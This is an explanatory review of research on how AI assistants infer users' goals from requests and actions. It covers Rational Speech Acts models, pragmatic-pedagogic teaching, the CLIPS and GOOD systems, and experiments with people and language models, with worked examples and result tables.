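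The listener can infer less from what a guest leaves out when extra words take effort. Adding "with milk" doubles the literal listener's probability of the right drink, which raises the guest's utility by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the effort of adding the words lowers utility by 0.5, the pragmatic listener's probability that "tea" means plain tea falls from 0.94 to 0.76, because some guests who want milk won't mention it. If the effort lowers utility by more than 0.69, a highly rational guest says "tea" for either drink, and the listener learns almost nothing from it.

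The inference also depends on which other messages the listener thinks were available. If "tea without milk" is added to the list of messages and takes no extra effort to say, a guest who wants plain tea now has a more precise option too. Both kinds of guest are then equally likely to say "tea", so the probability that "tea" means plain tea falls back to 1/2 whatever the value of β. An assistant with the wrong list of messages can therefore misread an ordinary request.

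The reasoning can continue beyond one round, with the speaker allowing for the pragmatic listener and the listener allowing for that in turn. At β = 1, the probability of plain tea rises from 3/4 to 5/6, then 7/8, and approaches 1. Wang and colleagues show that several theories of teaching and conversation differ mainly in how many rounds they include, with Rational Speech Acts models usually including one or two. They prove that if the two players' assumptions about each other differ slightly, the solution that the rounds approach changes only slightly. They suggest that stopping early often leaves the players far from that solution and more sensitive to mistakes about each other.

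### Teaching the assistant through the game

The speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model wants the listener to understand, whereas a user in an assistance game wants a result, such as a cup of tea, and cares about being understood only because it helps them get it.

Suppose half the guests want plain tea and half want tea with milk, and the right drink earns 1 point and the wrong one earns 0. Guests who want milk ask for it, and the others just say "tea". An assistant that takes words literally has to guess when it hears "tea", so guests who want plain tea get it half the time. Guests who want milk always get it, so the average score is 3/4. An assistant that takes "tea" to mean plain tea earns the full point with every guest. The guests' policy and this assistant's policy are best responses to each other, and no pair of policies can earn more.

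Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, extend this to longer tasks and to users who make mistakes. In each turn, the user sees what the assistant is doing and then acts according to

$$\pi_U(a_U \mid s, b, a_A; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_U, a_A; \theta)\big)$$

where b is the assistant's current belief and Q is the total reward the pair can expect. The assistant then revises its belief to b′ by the usual Bayesian update, with this formula as its user model. The two equations depend on each other. Q includes what the assistant will do next, which depends on the new belief b′, and b′ depends on how the user chose the action. A solution is a way of acting and a way of reading actions that fit together. Fisac and colleagues call it a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, because the user teaches and the assistant knows that it is being taught.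 They compute it backwards from the end of the task, finding such a fit at every step. The user is assumed to know the assistant's belief, or to be able to infer it from what the assistant does.

In the tea game, a user with β = 1 now chooses the message that gets the right drink with probability 0.73, and one with β = 4 does so with probability 0.98. The assistant's confidence after "tea" is therefore also 0.73 or 0.98, close to the earlier 0.75 and 0.94. But these equations don't include the words' ordinary meanings, so swapping the meanings of the two messages would work just as well, as it did with "soup" and "salad". Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the natural pairing, but note that their theory does not yet explain why. The Rational Speech Acts model avoids the problem by starting from a listener who takes words at their dictionary meaning.

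Their test uses actions instead of words. A user wants soup, but the kitchen robot believes the goal is salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, while only salad needs spinach, and only the robot can purée or toast. The user behaves the same way with two kinds of robot, doing nothing on the second turn. One kind assumes the user is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it learns too little from this and fails. The other expects the user to teach it. It infers that a user who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it makes soup.

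With four possible recipes, and the robot starting out with no idea which one the user wants, simulated pairs cooked the right dish this often:

| How reliably the user chooses | User acts as if alone | User teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

A very erratic user gains little from trying to teach the robot, because the robot cannot distinguish deliberate signals from mistakes. A moderately reliable user who teaches does about as well as a perfectly reliable one who does not.

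Fisac and colleagues did not test people. Malik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran what they call a very preliminary pilot. Twelve participants, ten with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual robots, only one of which was programmed to expect teaching. Each participant worked with each robot four times, with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The robot programmed to expect teaching did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five recipes, but there was no real difference with fewer. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

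The pilot is weak evidence that people teach without prompting, because the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected lessons and which was an "observer", and the result for five recipes is based on twelve games per robot. The participants' accounts are more encouraging, because many described behaving the same way with both robots. One described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot.

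### Telling the assistant what to do, or what matters

So far, the user has wanted only one thing, on one occasion. An assistant that will later make decisions alone needs to know more than which drink to serve today, and the message that helps it most today may be of little use next week. Sumers and colleagues study this trade-off using the example of a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms.

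Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its texture. Green is worth 2 points and blue −2, spots are worth 1 and stripes −1, and red and solid are worth nothing. A patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so there are 84 possible patches. The guide knows the values and can see the tourist's first patch, but not the later ones. The guide sends one message, which can be an instruction ("take the spotted green one") or a description of the reward ("green is worth 2"). A literal tourist who receives an instruction takes that mushroom if it is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. One who receives a description usually picks the mushroom that looks best according to it.

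The number of patches the tourist will visit, H, measures how much the tourist has to do unsupervised. The guide chooses the message with the highest average reward over all of them:

$$U(m) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(m) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{later}}(m)$$

Take a first patch with a spotted green, a solid green and a spotted red mushroom. The instruction earns 3 points here, while the description leaves the tourist choosing between two green mushrooms and earns about 2.5. On a random later patch, the spotted green mushroom is there only a third of the time, so the instruction is worth 0.75. The description is worth 1.28, because three-quarters of patches contain something green. The expected totals are:

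| Patches visited | "Take the spotted green one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 6.33 |

The description's advantage depends on the later patches being varied, as well as on the tourist choosing alone. If every later patch were a copy of the first, the instruction would be better however long the tourist kept picking. Sumers and colleagues likewise find, across all 84 starting patches, that instructions are better under close supervision and descriptions are better when the listener will face many unknown situations alone. With more mushrooms in each patch, instructions do better relative to descriptions on the immediate choice, because a single fact is less likely to identify the best mushroom.

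A pragmatic tourist can learn more than the message states by asking which values would have made the guide choose it. But an instruction from a guide who is thinking only of this patch reveals little about other patches. The tourist therefore has to estimate how far ahead the guide was looking. Sumers and colleagues' most flexible listener infers H and the values together:

$$L_1(w \mid s, m) \propto \sum_H S_1(m \mid w, s, H)\, P(H)\, P(w)$$

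Here w stands for the feature values and s for the visible patch. Short-sighted guides tend to give instructions and far-sighted guides tend to give descriptions, so the form of the message is a clue to H.

To see whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, whose itineraries had one visible patch followed by zero, one or three unknown ones. The participants picked messages from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, and never saw what the tourists did with the advice. Ninety-six of the 99 used both kinds of message. They favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more.

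Simulated listeners then received the 2,772 messages. Perfect choices would have earned 1.75 points per patch. Regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best mushroom, measured here over 25 choices by a listener that keeps learning from experience.

| How the listener interprets the message | Reward per future patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no message | – | 12.14 |
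| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes the guide planned for one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes the guide planned for four | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the number from the message | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Pragmatic reading helped mostly with instructions, whose literal meaning covers only one kind of mushroom. The listener that inferred the number of patches did slightly better than the one that knew it, at least on future reward. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not follow the theory exactly. Some participants with a long itinerary still gave short-sighted advice, so it was safer to judge by what they said.

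People also departed from the theory by telling the truth. A guide who cares only about reward should sometimes exaggerate, saying that spots are worth 2 instead of 1, because a noisy listener will then choose spotted mushrooms more reliably. Participants regularly sent the true message even when exaggerating would have earned more. The equilibrium equations did not include truthfulness, and an assistant that can count on it can draw stronger conclusions from each message. However, the experiment doesn't show how people describe their own wishes, because participants chose messages from a menu to pass on values that the experimenters had taught them.

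### Learning preferences from ordinary requests

Users rarely say whether a request is an instruction or a description. For *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), Lin, Fried and colleagues collected free text from pairs of people playing a flight-booking game. The user had a hidden set of preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each round both players saw three flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask the user to describe the one they wanted. Some users wrote short replies such as "jetblue one", others tried to state everything they liked and disliked, and many wrote something in between, such as "one stop that is short".

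A request of this kind carries two sorts of evidence. If the user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it happens to be expensive, the choice of flight suggests that they may like JetBlue or may like expensive flights. The choice of words suggests that the airline was what mattered. Lin and colleagues' user model mixes the two:

$$S_1(m \mid \theta, \mathcal{F}) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(m \mid \theta, \mathcal{F}) + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(m \mid \theta)$$

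$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of flights on offer. The first term is high for messages that would get the best of these flights booked, and the second is high for messages that describe the preferences themselves. The value of α is 1/2. The number of possible sentences is enormous, so the speaker chooses only among short messages from the training data.

The test used the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813. After each message, the model had to pick the user's favourite flight in each of 1,000 random sets of three new flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. It was right 59.1% of the time using both kinds of evidence, 57.8% using only the description of preferences, and 52.8% using only the flight the user was asking for. Someone who knew three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%.

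Combining the two kinds of evidence improves on descriptions alone by only 1.3 percentage points. The gain grows over a long game, because people keep mentioning the same few strong preferences while each new flight they ask for reveals something about all eight. Choosing the better kind of evidence for each message with hindsight would have raised the score to 62.9%, but the model cannot determine whether "i like the cheap jetblue flight" expresses a liking for JetBlue or just picks out a flight. These figures come from a small language model of the late 2010s that identified the flight a user was asking for only 74% of the time, so they are a better guide to the relative value of the two kinds of evidence than to what current assistants can achieve. They probably also overstate how well the method works, because it was tested on the most successful pairs, whose users were the best at making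 themselves clear.

### What people do when a word could mean several things

People combine this reasoning with planning over several turns. In a game from *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018), two players look for an object marked B2 in a small grid. One sees only the letters and the other only the digits, and each message can have at most two words. The player who sees the letters says "square". The partner sees that the square has no 2 and answers "circle". The first player now knows that the square is wrong, because the partner would otherwise have clicked on it, and picks the right circle.

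Khani and colleagues collected 1,680 of these games from 168 pairs of players. A model that planned ahead and reasoned about the partner's strategy predicted people's moves better than versions missing one of those abilities. Players did not score higher with practice, which suggests that they already had the skill.

Shared goals give listeners another way to resolve ambiguity. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, describe two people at a table, one of whom shouts "the glass!" The other moves the glass that is about to fall near her, because the speaker would have saved a glass within their own reach. She is reasoning about joint utility, or which division of the work would be best for the two of them together. Even toddlers reason this way. When an adult with free hands asks for one of two identical objects, toddlers tend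 to fetch the one the adult can't easily reach. They do so less often when the adult's hands are full.

In Stacy and colleagues' simulations, a player who knows the target can walk to it or name one feature, a colour or a shape, to a partner. With nine items, every feature fits at least two of them. Players who combined joint utility with pragmatic reasoning still earned 71.5% of the best possible score. Those who used joint utility alone earned 19.4%. Players following a Rational Speech Acts model that accounted for the effort of walking earned 3.7%, mainly because the speakers stopped sending messages they expected their partner to misread.

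Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, tested people on a similar game, in an experiment they first presented at a workshop in 2021. They recruited 28 students and kept 21, who played 650 usable trials with a programmed partner. Some words fitted two items, and a barrier stood near either the student or the partner. When it stood near the partner, one of the two items was a long walk for the partner, so it made sense for the student to deal with that item and for the word to mean the other one. In the simpler trials, students used the ambiguous word 91% of the time with the barrier near the partner, against 77% with it near themselves, and decided about 30% faster. The Rational Speech Acts model's use of the word instead fell from 17.5% to zero when the barrier was near the partner, because its listener treated distant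 items as just as likely as near ones.

In harder trials, which also required Grice-style reasoning about unused words, the barrier made no significant difference to what students said (65% against 63%). So the experiment supports the idea that people use joint utility as a shortcut, but not that they combine it with deeper pragmatic reasoning as effectively as Stacy and colleagues' simulated players do. An assistant's user model should therefore include the division of labour. For example, "Get the bowl" probably refers to a bowl that it makes sense for the assistant to fetch. CLIPS, which infers a user's goal from instructions and actions together, builds on the same idea of a joint plan.

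### Language models as speakers and listeners

Language models learn from text written by people who follow these conventions, so we might expect them to have learned much of the skill, and they largely have on tests of what a given remark means. *On the Same Wavelength* reports that earlier studies found large models can be highly accurate and, to an extent, make the same errors as people.

In other tests, including the guessing game in *On the Same Wavelength* (2025), the models take part in a conversation and are compared with human players.

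Speaking seems to be harder for AI models than interpreting. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites 2025 research on models that describe objects in pictures. Their descriptions contained needless detail and still often failed to single out the object, which breaks both halves of the maxim of quantity. The 2026 paper trains such models with a program that estimates where a listener would look while processing the description. This produced much better descriptions than rewarding the model only when the listener identified the right object.

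The difficulties grow when each player knows something different. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, gave language models a block-building task for four players. Three directors each see one side of a target structure, and a builder who can't see the target has 20 turns to assemble it from their instructions. The directors play the role of users who know what they want, and the builder plays the assistant.

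With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the structure advanced by an average of 5.8 percentage points per game. When all four players could see all three sides, it advanced by 10.1 points. A single builder with all three views and no directors gained 62.4 points and finished 92% of the structure. Most of the loss therefore appeared when the models had to communicate by message, even with no information hidden. However, the comparison overstates the effect of communicating, because the single builder also received a list of three legal moves at every step.

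VanderHoeven and colleagues then told the builder to check each instruction against Grice's maxims. This pragmatic prompt raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini played the directors (p ≈ 0.05), but made no significant difference with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the newer model's instructions were already clear enough for a literal listener. The evidence for this is weak, because the improvement with GPT-4.1-mini was borderline and was one of several comparisons. A tool that let the builder estimate how much each instruction would help before acting on it had a more consistent effect. Without it, the ordinary prompt produced a gain of 1.4 points and the pragmatic prompt produced none.

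They also sorted the directors' failures by maxim. (Grice used "flouting" for open breaches that convey something, but these were plain errors.)

| Maxim | What the director did | Effect on the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Got a block's colour, size or layer wrong | More failed moves |
| Relation | Asked for changes to a side that was already finished | More failed moves |
| Quantity | Wrote a long message | More failed and incorrect moves with GPT-4.1-mini, little effect with GPT-5.4-mini |
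| Manner | Gave two instructions in one turn | Almost none |

The pattern fits their theoretical argument. A better listener can recover the right instruction from a wordy or ambiguous message, but not from a false or irrelevant one, which doesn't contain it. As a speaker, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B caused fewer failed moves after training on 6,201 examples of instructions that builders had chosen to follow.

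The main experiments used small models and no human players, so they are a poor guide to how well the strongest assistants of 2026 would do with a real user. One result is still worth checking in larger models. When given inaccurate instructions, GPT-5.4-mini made more legal moves than GPT-4.1-mini, but the moves it made were no more correct. The more capable builder was better at finding a legal move in response to an inaccurate instruction, but often not the move the director wanted.

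## Tracking the user's goals through actions and dialogue

If a user sets out three plates and then asks for forks, an assistant can infer that they want three forks, but only if it saw the plates. To use such evidence, an assistant has to combine the user's actions with their words and keep updating its beliefs about the user's goal throughout the task. The systems CLIPS and GOOD both attempt this. CLIPS calculates probabilities over a list of goals that its designers wrote in advance, while GOOD has a language model write the possible goals as sentences during the conversation.

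### A user who plans for both players

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). The paper defines an assistance game in which the user can speak at any step and the intent θ is a goal, meaning a set of end states that would satisfy the user. An optimal pair of policies for the user and assistant is intractable to compute in general and may assume that people reason more strategically than they do, so CLIPS uses a fixed model of the user instead.

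The user in this model makes one plan for both players. For example, a user who wants a gem behind two locked doors works out who should fetch which key, starts on their own share, and expects the assistant to do the rest. For each goal, CLIPS computes a joint policy π, a Boltzmann distribution over pairs of actions that uses the expected cost of reaching the goal in place of reward.

The user's messages come from the same plan. The model simulates the next few steps, keeps the ones worth mentioning (such as picking up a key or unlocking a door), and chooses a few of them at random as a command c. A language model then puts the command into English. To interpret a real message m, CLIPS considers every command that the plan could have produced and asks the language model how probable the user's exact words would be for each:

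$$P(m \mid s, \pi) = \sum_{c} P_{\text{LM}}(m \mid c)\, P(c \mid s, \pi)$$

This user is less calculating than the speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model, who picks the words that will guide the listener best. The messages are still informative because they are short and describe the plan.

The belief update multiplies the evidence from speech by the evidence from action:

$$b_t(\theta, \pi) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta, \pi)\, P(m_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a_U^t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

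The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions, although the joint plan includes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that if the assistant counted its own actions as evidence, it could infer from not having moved so far that the user's goal requires no help.

Finally, the assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost under its beliefs. This method accounts for the assistant's current uncertainty but not for the chance to reduce it, so CLIPS never asks questions.

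### A request for a red key

In the game Doors, Keys & Gems, the user wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block the way to many of them, and each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The assistant can carry keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems.

In one problem, the user takes a few steps and says, "Can you pass me the red key?" An assistant that takes the request literally has no reason to prefer any of the three red keys, except perhaps the nearest. CLIPS infers that the user is heading for the yellow gem and fetches Key 2, which opens the way to it. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, reasons that someone who asks for a red key probably wants the red gem, and chooses Key 1.

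A simplified board with made-up numbers shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose all four gems are equally likely to be the user's goal at first. The user's steps then lead towards the yellow and blue gems, and only the routes to the yellow and red gems need a red key.

| Gem | Probability of these steps | Probability of this request | Belief from steps alone | Belief from request alone | Belief from both |
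|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.6 | 0.3 | 43% | 48% | 83% |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7% | 48% | 14% |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.01 | 43% | 2% | 3% |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.01 | 7% | 2% | under 1% |

The user's steps and request together suggest that the goal is the yellow gem, though neither is enough alone. The plan for getting that gem determines which red key to fetch.

The same calculation can lead CLIPS to do more than the user literally asks. In another problem, the user asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both. The calculation can also help when the goal is uncertain. When a user asks CLIPS to unlock "the red door" and there are two, CLIPS assigns the highest probability to the blue gem but opens the door that leads to both the blue and the green gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with an assistant that draws one goal at random from the same probability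 distribution and pursues it. That assistant opens the other door 66% of the time, which can leave the user unable to reach the green gem.

### How CLIPS compared with simpler assistants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for this game and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household where the user might be setting a table or gathering ingredients for a stew. Each VirtualHome problem had 6 to 12 possible goals. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the user's messages or only the user's actions, and with assistants that followed instructions literally. In the gem game, they also compared it with GPT-4V. A hundred people each judged half of the gem problems, guessing the goal and choosing how the robot should help.

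In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's chosen keys, doors or items that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that it chose. The GPT-4V figures include a correction that the researchers made after publication.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Length of plan relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doors, Keys & Gems** | | | | |
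| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Messages only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, most efficient reading | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, any valid reading | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| **VirtualHome** | | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Messages only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
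| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

CLIPS can't always give the true goal a probability near 1, because some problems leave several goals equally plausible. Its guesses about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average rating.

The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about whether language models can reason about what a user means, because CLIPS received an exact description of the board, whereas GPT-4V had to read it from a picture. GPT-4V made up labels and did not identify which gems were behind which doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected a language model to do much better with a written description. The comparisons with the partial versions of CLIPS are more informative, since those versions had the same planner and board description as the full version.

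Even these comparisons partly reflect the timing of the message. In the main experiment, the assistants learned nothing from what the user did after sending it. When they could keep learning, the actions-only version raised its precision in the gem game from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. Much of the message's value therefore came from its arriving early. In VirtualHome, the actions-only version came within 3% of the original CLIPS, but continued learning made CLIPS itself 12% slower. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace that slowdown to one problem in which the assistant and the simulated user got stuck reacting to each other.

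The simulated user also followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes users do, so the experiment is weaker evidence about users who plan differently. CLIPS inferred the wrong gem in only one of the gem problems, where the user had pursued the true goal inefficiently, and it confidently gave the wrong help.

The larger obstacle is that the designer must list the user's possible goals in advance. In the gem game, CLIPS considers four gems, four ways the user might weigh effort and 33 values of β, which makes 528 combinations. It also tries every command that each plan could produce. This is manageable for four gems, but no designer can list every dinner that a shopper might want.

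### Goals that appear during the conversation

The open-universe assistance games of Ma and colleagues don't need such a list. The term "open-universe" comes from an extension of POMDPs that allows an unknown number of objects. For example, a shopping robot in such a model doesn't need to know beforehand which products the shop stocks. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of their original paper, applies the same idea to the user's goals.

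The change to CIRL is small on paper. A set of goals $G_t$ replaces the fixed θ, and both its size and its contents can change at each step. The state becomes the pair $(s_t, G_t)$, and the transition rule now covers changes in the user's goals as well as changes in the world. Each goal g is a sentence that corresponds to a set of acceptable states $S_g$, and the reward counts how many current goals the world satisfies:

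$$R(s_t, G_t) = \sum_{g \in G_t} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in S_g]$$

Suppose a shopper's goals are "vanilla cake for twelve" and "no dairy". A basket with the right quantities but ordinary butter scores 1 out of 2. A dairy-free basket that makes only a small cake also scores 1, although the basket with butter could make a guest ill. The score also depends on how the goals are worded, because splitting the first goal into "vanilla cake" and "cake for twelve" would make it worth 2 points instead of 1. A designer who wanted allergies to override other wishes would need a different reward, which the broader framework allows.

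In the model, goals can appear and lapse. For example, the goal of buying flour drops out of the set once the flour is in the basket. The assistant has to track which goals are active, so its belief is over sets of sentences. Calculating this belief exactly is intractable. Ma and colleagues approximate it with a method called GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), for which they make "no claims of optimality or convergence."

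### Proposing, pruning and ranking

GOOD starts with a placeholder goal. It then repeatedly talks to the user or acts, revises its list of candidate goals, and decides which are certain enough to act on. Each candidate is a short list of things the user may want. For the cake, one candidate might be "vanilla cake for twelve, no dairy" and another "vanilla sponge, oat milk, candles".

After each exchange, a language model reads the conversation and proposes a few new candidates with up to eight items each. These candidates can include things the user hasn't mentioned. The model then removes candidates that are irrelevant, unsafe or very similar to others.

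To rank the rest, GOOD samples 30% of the possible pairs and asks a language model which candidate in each pair better represents what the user wants. A clear winner gets two winning points and the loser gets two losing points. If the model considers both equally likely, each gets one winning point, and if it considers both equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. GOOD treats a candidate with W winning points and L losing points as having an unknown win rate, and describes that rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a limited number of trials. The mean is

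$$\frac{W + 1}{W + L + 2}$$

A candidate counts as certain if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses give 6 winning points and a mean of 7/8, which is enough. A candidate with one clear defeat needs eight clear wins. The variance limit has no effect at these settings, since any candidate with a mean of at least 0.85 has a variance below 0.017.

A mean of 0.875 estimates how often the candidate wins comparisons, not the probability that it is what the user wants. Two similar candidates can both score 0.875 if they both beat everything else. GOOD passes both the certain and the uncertain candidates to a language model that chooses the next actions, and the uncertain ones can become topics for further questions.

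The earliest version, described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), was closer to CLIPS. It prompted a language model to play a person with each candidate goal and calculated how probable the user's actual words would be from that person. Someone who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of cocoa.

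That version had a useful way to detect that the right goal was missing. It included an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model played a person without being told what they wanted. If the user then said "I'd like something refreshing", the Unspecified Goal might explain the words better than wanting cocoa or noodles would. GOOD would then propose new goals. CLIPS has no such option and must divide all of its probability among the goals it was given.

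To test ranking alone, the revised version replaced users with 30 multiple-choice questions. Each question had five answers, and a language model wrote four versions of each answer, for 20 candidates in total. Pairwise comparison ranked a version of the right answer first every time, while asking the model directly for the likeliest candidate succeeded about 60% of the time. But when the model had to write its own ten candidates, which might not include the right answer, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, and no other method did better than 37%. These results show that a good ranking method can't make up for a missing candidate, though multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for shoppers.

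### Shopping, tidying and writing code

Ma and colleagues first tested open-universe games in a text-based grocery shop and in AI2-THOR, a simulated home where a robot can move and use objects. The revised paper has ten user profiles for each setting. One shopper has a nut allergy and likes light lemon cake, and another chooses dinner by reading tarot cards. The robot's users want help with jobs such as making breakfast or putting valuables in a safe. A language model uses the profile to play the user and reveals preferences gradually. The revised paper also adds ten profiles for writing Python code and five for fixing problems in existing software.

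Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with assistants that read the full conversation or a summary of it but kept no list of goals. They also tested a simpler GOOD, which replaced the pairwise comparisons with a request to pick the likeliest candidate. People on the research platform Prolific scored a small set of runs with GPT-4.1-mini:

| What people rated | Full conversation, no goal list | GOOD with pairwise comparisons | GOOD with a simple request |
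|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery basket | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| Robot's actions | 44% | 63% | 62% |
| Grocery conversation | 69% | 76% | 72% |
| Robot conversation | 67% | 87% | 89% |

These ratings support keeping an explicit list of goals, but not the more elaborate ranking method, which did no better overall than a simple request. The 2025 thesis version had a less favourable result: human raters found no significant advantage, in either the shop or the home, over an assistant that read the whole conversation.

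The main results of the revised version rely on language models as judges. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and model ratings, but each is calculated from only three average scores, one per method. For the robot, the model rated pairwise GOOD 28 points above the simpler version, while human ratings of the two differed by 2 points.

With these judges, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the assistants without goal lists in all four settings, including both kinds of coding. This is a lenient standard because GOOD had seven configurations and each rival had one. The gaps between GOOD and its rivals were larger for coding and household tasks than for groceries, where many baskets would satisfy the same shopper. GOOD also cost more per round and usually took more rounds.

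### Gains and losses when goals are sentences

An assistant that records goals as sentences can describe goals its designers didn't foresee, and users can read them. A shopper who sees "vanilla cake, whole milk, candles" on the assistant's list can object to the milk before the assistant buys it. Ma and colleagues leave such corrections to future work. Their judges gave GOOD high marks for making its actions traceable to its goals, but the scoring penalised any system without a visible list of goals, which favoured GOOD by design.

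Probabilities are harder to get right because Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that exclude one another. This is easy to arrange for four gems, but "vanilla cake" and "cake for twelve" can both be true. If a shopper is equally likely to want vanilla or chocolate and the candidates are "vanilla cake", "vanilla sponge" and "chocolate cake", equal weights make vanilla twice as likely as chocolate only because of the wording. Pruning near-duplicates reduces this problem, and pairwise win rates avoid having to divide a total of 1 among overlapping goals. But the assistant can't determine from those rates how much it risks by acting now.

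Judging candidates by probability alone also favors vague ones. "Buy cake ingredients" is true whenever "buy ingredients for a vanilla cake" is true, so it can't be less probable, yet it gives the assistant less to act on. GOOD's question about which candidate is "more representative" mixes likelihood with usefulness.

The choice of language model matters too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored the user's words with base models, because further training to follow instructions or please raters can make a model overconfident. The thesis version of GOOD used Llama 3 models trained to follow instructions. On a multiple-choice test with 20 candidates, the model with 8 billion parameters was right 94% of the time and the one with 70 billion was right 88% of the time, so a larger model isn't necessarily a better source of these probabilities. The method also needed open models, because it had to read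 the probabilities of words that the model hadn't generated.

CLIPS can also calculate how many steps each action saves for each goal, so it opens the door that leads to two gems. GOOD has no such calculation for a goal like "a cosy, nostalgic dinner" and relies on a language model's judgement to choose an action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also write intents as sentences, but they weight them and use the weights to decide when to ask a question.

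*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a cooking robot that infers open-ended goals from what a user says and does. When a user asks for "a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, a language model proposes dishes that fit both the request and the action. The model then scores how strongly each dish and each stated preference calls for each possible next step. "Fruit oatmeal", for example, calls for fetching oats and cutting fruit. The robot adds up these scores over several future steps and begins the best sequence.

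BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than GOOD, and fewer than versions of BALI that used only language or only actions. GOOD doesn't learn from the user's physical actions, so some of BALI's advantage over it came from having more evidence. BALI's scores are a language model's judgements of relevance. They replace the planning costs that CLIPS calculates, but they don't solve the problem of calibration.

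### When the user's goal changes

Ma and colleagues argue that conversation violates CIRL's assumption that θ is fixed and that the user knows it from the start. They draw on psychological research on how people construct preferences when asked about them, and on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as partial plans that people fill in as they act. On this view, a shopper who has never thought about icing has no hidden preference about it for the assistant to discover.

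θ could still be fixed if it describes something deeper than the current request. A user who asks for a restaurant in Manhattan and then switches to Brooklyn may have wanted one near a friend all along, and only just learned where the friend will be. θ could also be a rule for what the user would want in every circumstance. The mathematics would still work, but we could no longer assume that the user can see θ. Such a rule also doesn't help if the user's answer depends on how the assistant asks. If a shopper would choose lemon icing when the assistant offers lemon first and chocolate when it offers chocolate first, the rule contains both answers and can't determine which question the assistant should ask.

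An assistant that treats a changeable goal as fixed can also infer the wrong goal. Suppose Manhattan and Brooklyn are initially equally likely, and the user names the place they currently want 95% of the time and the other place 5% of the time. The user says "Manhattan" in three messages and "Brooklyn" in the fourth. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal treats the last message as a probable slip and gives Brooklyn a probability of 0.3%, compared with 69% if the assistant instead allows a 10% chance that the user changes their mind between messages. Words such as "actually" would raise the probability of Brooklyn further, because people use them to announce a change.

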